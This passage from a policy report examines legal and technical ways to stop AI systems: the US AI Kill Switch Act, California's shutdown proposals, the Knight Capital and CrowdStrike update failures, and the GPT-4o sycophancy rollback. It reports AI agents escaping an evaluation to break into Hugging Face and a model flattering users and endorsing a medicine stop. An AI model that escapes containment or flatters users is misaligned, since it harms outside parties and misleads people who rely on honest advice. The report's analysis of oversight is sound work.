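Preservation keeps evidence for investigators and allows a later restart. But the weights of a dangerous model also continue to exist, so the company has to keep them secure.

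Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, the higher penalty would be more than 14 times its daily revenue. It would be less of a deterrent to a company with tens of billions in revenue. The bill also excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

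The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

This process is much better suited to disputes over whether an order was justified than to deciding when a repaired system may restart. If the Secretary had issued an order against Fable 5 under this procedure on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic's deadline for requesting reconsideration would have passed on 14 June, long before it had a new classifier to show. By the end of the month it would have had a repaired system, but no formal way to present it to the department. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill doesn't say when an order ends, what evidence would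 justify a restart or how soon an official must respond. Rules on these points would be easy to add, and they would make it less risky to issue an order early, since everyone would know how to end it.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The attack might fall outside the bill for at least two reasons.

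The first is that every covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or probing a system to find its weaknesses. The agents escaped during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes.

A lawyer for the government could reply that the agents were no longer being tested once they left the test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. This reading seems more sensible, since the exclusion presumably exists so that companies can safely provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could have argued that the agents were still working on the test they had been set. Adding a sentence to the bill that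 ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test would resolve the ambiguity.

The other difficulty is that one of the models the agents used does not meet two of the bill's conditions. The agents used an unreleased research model along with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI did not offer the unreleased model to customers and earned nothing from it.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol might fail the revenue condition, which counts income from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 went on general release in July 2026, so it could not have earned anything from the public in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill would leave out every new model until at least the January after its release. It would have left out Fable 5 for the same reason. The sponsors probably meant to count a company's revenue from a whole line of models, but the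 text doesn't say so. The Secretary could fix this by using the power to update the definitions of covered companies and technology. That power does not cover the definition of a covered incident, so Congress would have to clarify the testing exclusion itself.

An order under the bill would also have come late. During the attack, nobody outside OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, so the Secretary would not have known which company to order. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and would have had until 4 August to report it, but it had locked down the weights by 23 July. An order could still have helped by requiring an outside body to confirm the shutdown, because OpenAI did not find the last checkpoint until 29 July.

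### Supporters, rival bills and prospects

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down a system that escapes control. The June suspension supports his point about process, because the government acted under a law written for other purposes and gave Anthropic little explanation. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and two other advocacy groups endorsed the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

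The case for requiring stop mechanisms is stronger than the case for the bill's triggers. A developer that has never built a way to suspend one pattern of use will have only drastic options in an emergency, whoever gives the order. Building and testing such mechanisms costs little compared with the $100 million of computing power that brings a system under the bill. Giving one official the power to halt a commercial service is riskier, because the official may act on poor evidence or for political reasons, and the bill lets an order take effect before any court has reviewed it. Waiting for judicial review would be dangerous in a real emergency, so a better safeguard would be for the order to lapse after a short time unless the government shows a court why it is still needed.

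The main rival bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on the same day. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could use this power before any damage occurred and, because it covers development, might also be able to apply it to an unreleased model. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would require developers to write plans for managing severe risks and to submit to review by independent organisations.

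The two bills' sponsors also disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed.

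WLRN describes two more proposals from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which they define as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance.

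In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. PolicyRisk (2026) lists at least eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no roll-call votes. Lieu said in November that Congress could pass the bill before its term ended in January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, and that their party won majorities in both chambers in the November elections.

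### The European stop button and California's proposal

The European Union has already put a stop requirement into law for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

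This EU article helps a person supervising one system, such as a bank employee who sees a credit model rejecting every applicant. H.R. 9917 concerns a government order to the developer, which could affect all of the developer's customers at once. The EU article has the advantage of requiring a safe state, which the bill doesn't mention. But Perez points out that such requirements rarely specify what counts as a safe state, who may stop the system and when, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

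California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revisited the issue. The order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law but did not itself require a stop mechanism, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Newsom said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

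Under the order, officials had to consider whether such a mechanism was technically feasible and whether the law should require an independent organisation to verify continually that it worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Continual checks are important because an update can disable a mechanism that passed its last test. Officials also had to consider adding loss of control to the incidents that companies must report. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the proposal named the Hugging Face attack as an example, so the expanded list would cover the kind of case that H.R. 9917 may miss.

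The state released the resulting recommendations on 18 November, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

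California's proposal addresses several weaknesses in H.R. 9917. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could act on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, without waiting for damage. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

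A rule requiring the least restrictive measure would have helped in June, because it would have made officials consider whether blocking one technique was enough before they cut off a whole class of users. But a company has to build the narrower measures in advance, and withdrawing an order "once the danger has passed" still requires someone to decide what evidence proves that it has.

Independent verification depends on auditors being able to report bad news without risking future work. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they can keep working with them. Under the recommendations, the state would license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, so that developers don't choose their own. California's legislature would have to pass the recommendations into law, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra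 has promised to work quickly with legislators on shutdown authority and incident reporting.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied 1,213 AI incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them, which helps to show which powers to stop AI systems are missing in practice. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, following a protocol he had fixed in advance.

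Where somebody could have stopped an agentic system or a physical harm but didn't, they mostly lacked technical capacity rather than legal authority. This suggests that a law granting authority would not be enough for agents, because companies might be unable to carry out the government's orders. A requirement to build stop mechanisms, such as the one in H.R. 9917, addresses the technical gap more directly.

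The 80 percent figure does not show how often dangerous AI systems go unstopped. If an operator halts a system before it hurts anyone, there may be no incident to record, so a collection of harmful incidents will contain too few successful stops. Some harms, such as a single defamatory answer, are also over before anyone could intervene. Using two models guards against errors specific to one, but both may misread an incident in the same way. Judging whether somebody could have stopped a system is also less certain than judging whether somebody did, because it concerns events that didn't happen.

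Perez's legal survey covered forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

He proposes a duty to maintain stop mechanisms at every point where an agentic system can be halted, and an emergency power to order a stop at the level of infrastructure, such as the computers that agents run on. Supervisors and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence that a stop must be based on. He also calls for fallbacks that don't depend on AI, because he expects some stops to fail.

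## Faulty updates that removed control: Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

A company can obey an order to stop or repair a system only if its controls still work. In two well-documented cases, a routine update undermined those controls. In 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out why its software was flooding the market with orders. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, most of which it could not repair remotely.

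Knight's software followed fixed rules for splitting up share orders. CrowdStrike's product includes machine learning models, but the faulty file held matching rules written by its engineers and was unrelated to those models. Although neither system was a modern AI model, the failures matter for AI because they arose in parts that AI systems also have: programs, settings and data files that must match one another across many machines. A new version of an agent's harness can fail to reach one server, or crash on a new settings file, whichever model the agent uses.

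### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. Most public knowledge of the failure comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to an SEC press release (2013), without admitting or denying the findings.

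On 1 August 2012, the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code so that SMARS could take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The engineers also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Setting it to "yes" had once activated Power Peg and would now activate the new code.

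Power Peg had become dangerous while it was out of use. It originally counted the shares traded for each customer's order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would send orders without limit.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

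The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Power Peg was a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, so anyone who read the emails might have wondered why it was producing errors.

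When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

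### Why the rollback made it worse

Knight's staff suspected the newest change, which is usually sensible, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This spread the fault to those servers, because they still contained Power Peg and customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes".

| Code in use on a server | Flag on the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old code, before 1 August | Not set | Normal trading, with Power Peg inactive |
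| New code | Set | Correct handling of the order |
| Old code, on the eighth server and then on the other seven | Set | Power Peg sends orders without limit |

The old code had been safe only because no order carried the flag. Knight restored its earlier software, but incoming orders now carried the flag. A complete rollback would also have cleared the flag or rejected orders for the new programme.

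The same thing could happen to the company with the invoice agent. Suppose an old version of its harness had a setting called "auto" that let the agent pay without approval. In the new version, "auto" only makes the agent read incoming invoices automatically. If staff restore the old harness and leave the setting on, the agent will start paying bills that nobody has approved.

Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have been a better first step than repairing it, because each minute of trading cost Knight about $10 million on average. But disconnecting it would also have interrupted legitimate orders, and Knight had no procedures for such an incident. The SEC concluded that technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

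### The automatic limit Knight lacked

The unwanted shares were accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so it did not stop the trading. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

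By a rough calculation, an automatic limit could have acted within seconds. Knight's unwanted positions reached a total of $6.65 billion over 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The positions probably grew more slowly at first, because the fault began on one server, but even a tenth of the average rate would have taken the account past its limit in about eight seconds.

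A limit for the whole firm would have to be higher, to leave room for ordinary business. If Knight had set it at $100 million, an automatic block would have stopped new orders after about 40 seconds at the average rate, or about seven minutes at a tenth of that rate. If the loss had stayed in proportion to the positions, it would have been around $7 million.

The SEC mentions another possible control, which compares the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a customer has asked for 1,000 shares and Knight has already bought 1,000, any further purchase for that customer is a mistake. This check works without anyone deciding how large a position is too large. It should run in a separate program between SMARS and the exchanges, because an update to SMARS could otherwise disable it, as the change in 2005 disabled Power Peg's count.

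Knight already used such controls in one trading group, where it automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded limits on profit and loss. In October 2011, test data left in another system had cost it nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but, according to the SEC, did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

For the invoice agent, the equivalent is a daily payment limit enforced by the bank. The limit would still apply after a faulty update to the harness or a faulty attempt to undo that update.

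### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which monitors their computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can observe almost everything the machine does. An error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

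The company updated the sensor by releasing new versions of the code and by sending out data files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour. The data files let the company respond to a new kind of attack without changing the code.

In February 2024 a new sensor version added a way to examine messages between programs on the same computer. The feature's definition listed 21 fields for each event, but the code supplied only 20. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch stayed hidden for almost five months because every pattern the company had sent out contained a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

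On 19 July the company released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in that field. The sensor tried to read the twenty-first item in a list of 20. It treated whatever came next in memory as the location of the missing item, and Windows crashed because that location was invalid.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch earlier:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
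| Tools that built the sensor | They did not compare the number of fields defined with the number supplied |
| Twelve automated test cases | All had a wildcard in the twenty-first field |
| Stress test in March | It used a pattern that matched any value |
| Four live releases in March and April | None used the twenty-first field |
| Program that validated each data file | It relied on the definition, which wrongly promised 21 fields |
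| The sensor itself | It did not check that an item existed before reading it |

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) acknowledges that the company relied partly on the success of the four live releases when it deployed the July patterns. But those releases never used the field at issue, so they provided no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike wrote both documents about its own failure. The root cause analysis is more credible than most such accounts because it includes a memory record from a crashed machine, which other engineers can interpret. The company also hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code.

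### Why the file skipped the staged rollout

CrowdStrike released new code in stages, but not new data files. It installed new sensor versions on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and then offered them to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. A hospital that kept its most important computers on an older sensor version would still have received the July data file, and those computers would have crashed if the version was from February or later.

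CrowdStrike classed the files as configuration data and designed them to reach customers quickly. Speed matters because customers remain exposed to a new attack technique until they receive the pattern for it. But a program that misreads a data file can crash as badly as one with a faulty instruction, so the distinction between data and code is a poor guide to risk.

Certification had the same gap. CrowdStrike submitted each new sensor version to Microsoft's testing programme for Windows drivers, and the tests used the data files current at the time. A sensor certified in February could therefore receive a file in July that the certification had not covered.

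In an AI system, too, one wrong line in a settings file could make the harness crash on start-up or remove the rule that holds large payments for approval. Operators may still be tempted to draw the same distinction, because a new system prompt or a changed tool description is only text and can look too minor for the checks that apply to new weights or code.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Of the computers that received it in those 78 minutes, 8.5 million crashed, according to a Microsoft figure reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024). If the company had first sent the file to one in every thousand of those machines and then waited, about 8,500 would have crashed.

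### Why the computers stayed broken

The withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file. It did not restore those already stuck crashing and restarting, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out. After each crash, Windows restarted and loaded CrowdStrike's driver early, so that the sensor could catch malicious software before it ran. The driver then read the faulty file from the disk, and the computer crashed again at the next relevant message between programs.

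CrowdStrike had a corrected file available. According to its *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*, the sensor would use the corrected file if it was on the disk, even if the faulty one was there too. But a computer had to stay running long enough to download the file from the company's servers, and the faulty update prevented many from doing so, which meant the company could not fix them remotely.

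Customers therefore had to repair each machine by hand, restarting it in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and deleting the file, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores software testing dilemmas*. Tech Monitor reports that Microsoft released a recovery tool that worked through safe mode or by starting the computer from a separate medium. Ordinary remote-management programs were little use because they also need Windows to keep running. If each repair took ten minutes, 8.5 million repairs would take about 1.4 million hours.

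By 25 July, more than 97 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, and by 29 July the number online was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines were repaired.

### Installing all of an update or none of it

Knight's eighth server is an example of partial installation, in which some machines run the new version and others the old one. The remedy is to make installation all-or-nothing. On a single machine, the installer writes the complete new version next to the old one, checks it and then switches over in one step. If the power fails before the switch, the old version is still intact.

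With a group of servers, the operator also needs to wait until every server confirms that it has the new version before turning on the new function. Under this rule, Knight would have begun accepting flagged orders only after all eight servers had confirmed. One broken server could hold up the whole release, so the operator needs a rule for taking such a server out of service.

Version checks make these confirmations reliable. Each machine can compute a short fingerprint from its code and settings, and a central program can compare the fingerprints and flag any machine that differs. The SEC noted that a simple double-check by a person could have found the one server of eight that Knight missed, but manual checks don't work for thousands of servers.

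Machines can also check compatibility at the moment of use. CrowdStrike's corrected sensor compares the number of fields a data file requires with the number the code supplies, and no longer reads past the end of the list. Knight could have avoided its problem by giving the new programme a new flag, which the old code on the eighth server would probably have ignored.

### Staged rollout for data, and what a stage has to test

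CrowdStrike now sends data files to a small group of machines first, then to successively larger groups, and gathers measurements at each stage before continuing. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical equipment. They can also keep a machine on a particular version of the data, which protects it from a faulty new file but leaves it without patterns for the latest attacks.

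A staged rollout is useful only if the early stages use the new function. Knight installed its code in stages over several days, but the exchange's programme did not start until 1 August. No customer order carried the flag before then, so the stages could not reveal how a server without the new code would handle one. Sending a flagged test order to each server while it was disconnected from the exchange would have exposed the problem.

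Test cases have to cover rarely used options for the same reason. CrowdStrike now tests every field with a specific value instead of a wildcard. Staff testing the invoice agent would need to create a test bill large enough to trigger the rule for large payments.

### Returning to the last good version

Some faults will get past every test, so a machine should be able to recover from a bad update by itself. A common design divides its storage into two partitions, separate areas that can each hold a complete version of the software:

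1. The machine keeps running the current version from partition A while it writes the update to partition B.
2. It restarts from B. A small start-up program counts each attempt.
3. If the new version works properly for a set time, the machine marks it as good and resets the count.
4. If three attempts fail, the start-up program goes back to A, which still holds the last good version.

The start-up program and its counter have to be outside both partitions and should rarely change, or a faulty update could break them too. Each partition also needs its own copy of the data files. If CrowdStrike's sensor had reverted to older code but still read the July file from a shared folder, it might have crashed again, because the fault had been in the code since February.

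The most difficult choice is how to define "works properly". A machine that has started may still be unable to receive a repair, so the test should include contacting the update server. It should also include a sample of the machine's real work. Even with these checks, this design would not have saved Knight, because its servers never crashed. They kept sending orders, and only a limit on their output could have stopped them.

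CrowdStrike says its sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the system into safe mode. The company doesn't say how often this has worked. Attackers might exploit automatic recovery by deliberately crashing a security program to force it into an older version or a reduced mode. The machine should therefore alert staff whenever it falls back, and should not return to versions with known security flaws.

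Operators still need a way to repair a machine when automatic recovery fails, and it must not depend on the component that received the update. This could be a separate start-up disk for a physical computer, or the hosting provider's console for an agent in a data centre, where staff can replace the harness without starting it. CrowdStrike has built a recovery toolkit that works from outside the sensor. A company that lets an AI agent install its software updates would need a similar arrangement, because an agent disabled by a bad update couldn't install the correction.

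### A stop mechanism with its own update channel

On 3 November 2026, CrowdStrike launched the AI Kill Switch, a product for stopping AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. An authorised administrator can use it to end a running agent, keep it from starting again and cut its access to the company network. CrowdStrike says the product stops agents "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint", where the endpoint is the computer the agent runs on. The product builds on the Falcon sensor, the program that crashed in 2024, which CrowdStrike (2026) says is on hundreds of millions of devices.

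The design has the advantages that it does not rely on the model to obey and that many companies already have the sensor. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga said in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time. Keeping the mechanism working through years of sensor updates is also difficult.

A faulty update could disable the stop mechanism without anyone noticing. It could also stop every agent in thousands of companies at once, for example if a rule meant to block one agent matched all of them. If an update broke the sensor, a fail-closed design would stop all the agents, while a fail-open design would let them keep running without this control.

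An emergency stop also has to take effect within seconds, while a staged rollout is deliberately slow. The vendor can meet both needs by separating commands from updates. Changes to the sensor's code and general rules would go through the full staged rollout. The emergency command would be a short message in a fixed format, naming one agent and one group of machines, and the vendor would have tested every field beforehand. The vendor would have to release any new kind of command as an ordinary update before using it.

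Each stage of an update should include a stop drill, in which the sensor ends a harmless test agent and confirms that it can't restart. The administrator's console should list every machine whose sensor is missing, out of date or in safe mode, because an agent on such a machine might keep running after a stop command, much as Power Peg remained on Knight's eighth server. CrowdStrike's launch announcement does not say whether the AI Kill Switch still works when the sensor has put a computer into safe mode.

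Customers should also keep a stop mechanism that CrowdStrike cannot update, such as the bank's power to freeze the invoice agent's account. They should be able to trigger it without using a computer that runs the Falcon sensor.

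## Rolling back a model: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

A faulty update to an AI model can be much harder to notice than CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed computers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. ChatGPT kept running normally, and the people who tried the new version before its release had seemed to like it. OpenAI took three days to conclude that something was wrong and about two more to restore the old version.

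### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* is a short explanation from the days after the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training, the tests and the decision to release the update. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and tell them what they want to hear.

| Date in April 2025 | What happened |
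|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 | The update reaches all users. |
| Sunday 27 | After two days of monitoring, staff conclude that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night they change the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday 28 | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Tuesday 29 | Free users have the earlier version back. |

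MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that paid subscribers waited slightly longer than free users for the rollback. The prompt change was a sensible interim measure because OpenAI could make it within hours, but it did not change the model's weights. The rollback was slower because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable while it switched versions.

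OpenAI says that besides praising users excessively, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### How several improvements combined into a fault

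OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

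A simplified example shows how this can happen. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has a weight of 80 percent and user ratings have 20 percent, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. The developer then adds another signal with the same scores and weight as user ratings, which reduces the main signal's weight to 60 percent. The flattering answer now wins by 6.6 to 6.4, although the honest answer would have won with either of the two new signals alone.

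### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. These results were positive too.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was also weak because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A good score therefore showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers deserved approval. Asking users a week later whether they still thought the advice was good would have been a more independent measure.

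Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed these impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

The decision was difficult, because a company that delayed every update over a vague impression would release very few. But OpenAI could have tested the impression in a few days at most. For example, testers could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often each version endorsed the proposal. If the old version had endorsed 10 percent of the proposals and the new one 25 percent, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

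### The new release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination (false statements presented as fact), deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give hands-on testing more weight;
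- let volunteers try some models before launch;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

It had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be small.

In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. The model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed nearly two months later.

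OpenAI also publishes more about its smaller updates. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety report on an update of 7 October, covers health advice, hallucinations and deception of users. On 29 October OpenAI updated Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. In the accompanying report, the company disclosed that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to Infobae. Luna's score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The new version still made errors less often than the August model.

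OpenAI therefore kept its promise to disclose limitations, but it released the update despite a decline in one of the areas it had said could block a launch.

### How many sessions it takes to find a rare fault

How rare a fault a staged rollout can reveal depends on the number of sessions in its early stages. If a fault affects a fraction p of sessions, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent sessions is

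1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that occurs in 1 of 10,000 sessions has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 30,000 sessions. For a fault that occurs in a small fraction p of sessions, reaching that chance takes about 3 divided by p sessions.

A fault that appears may still go unrecognised. The user may not know that an answer is wrong, or may notice and not report it. If only one occurrence in a hundred leads to a report that staff recognise, the trial needs a hundred times as many sessions to detect the fault as it would if they recognised every occurrence.

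| Share of sessions with the fault | Sessions for a 95% chance that it appears | Sessions if staff recognise 1 occurrence in 10 | Sessions if staff recognise 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

For a small operator, even the first appearance can take too long. An invoice agent that handles 200 invoices a day needs 150 days to process 30,000. The company could instead run the new version, without access to the bank, on several years of old invoices and have a clerk examine every case where its output differs from the recorded payment.

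A provider as large as OpenAI would instead have trouble finding the faulty sessions. If it gave an update to one in every thousand of 500 million weekly users, and each had one session that week, a fault in 1 of 10,000 sessions would appear in about 50 of the 500,000 sessions.

Sycophancy also differs from a rare fault because every version of a model sometimes flatters users, so testers have to detect an increase. If flattery rose from 2 to 3 percent of sessions, a standard statistical comparison would need about 3,800 sessions with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. OpenAI can easily run a trial of that size, but it would reveal the increase only if someone had decided to measure flattery.

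### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers for weeks because of faults in the infrastructure that ran them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes what went wrong:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and the share peaked at 16 percent two days later.
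- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into computer code.
- In late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each next word. The rewrite removed a workaround from December 2024 that engineers thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

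Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. By the approximation above, a sample of about 375 requests would have had a 95 percent chance of including a misrouted one. The fault still lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, so the obstacle was recognising the fault.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company had released changes to small groups first, but this didn't reveal the faults either. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations with bad answers. Users' complaints were confusing because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. Once a message had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none.

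Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the changes to the servers and the word-selection code. Restoring earlier weights would not have helped, because the weights had not caused the problem. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a correctly configured server can't show that customers' requests are going to other servers.

### A rollback in the harness

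Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Its account of the rollback, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline in quality to three changes in the product around the model.

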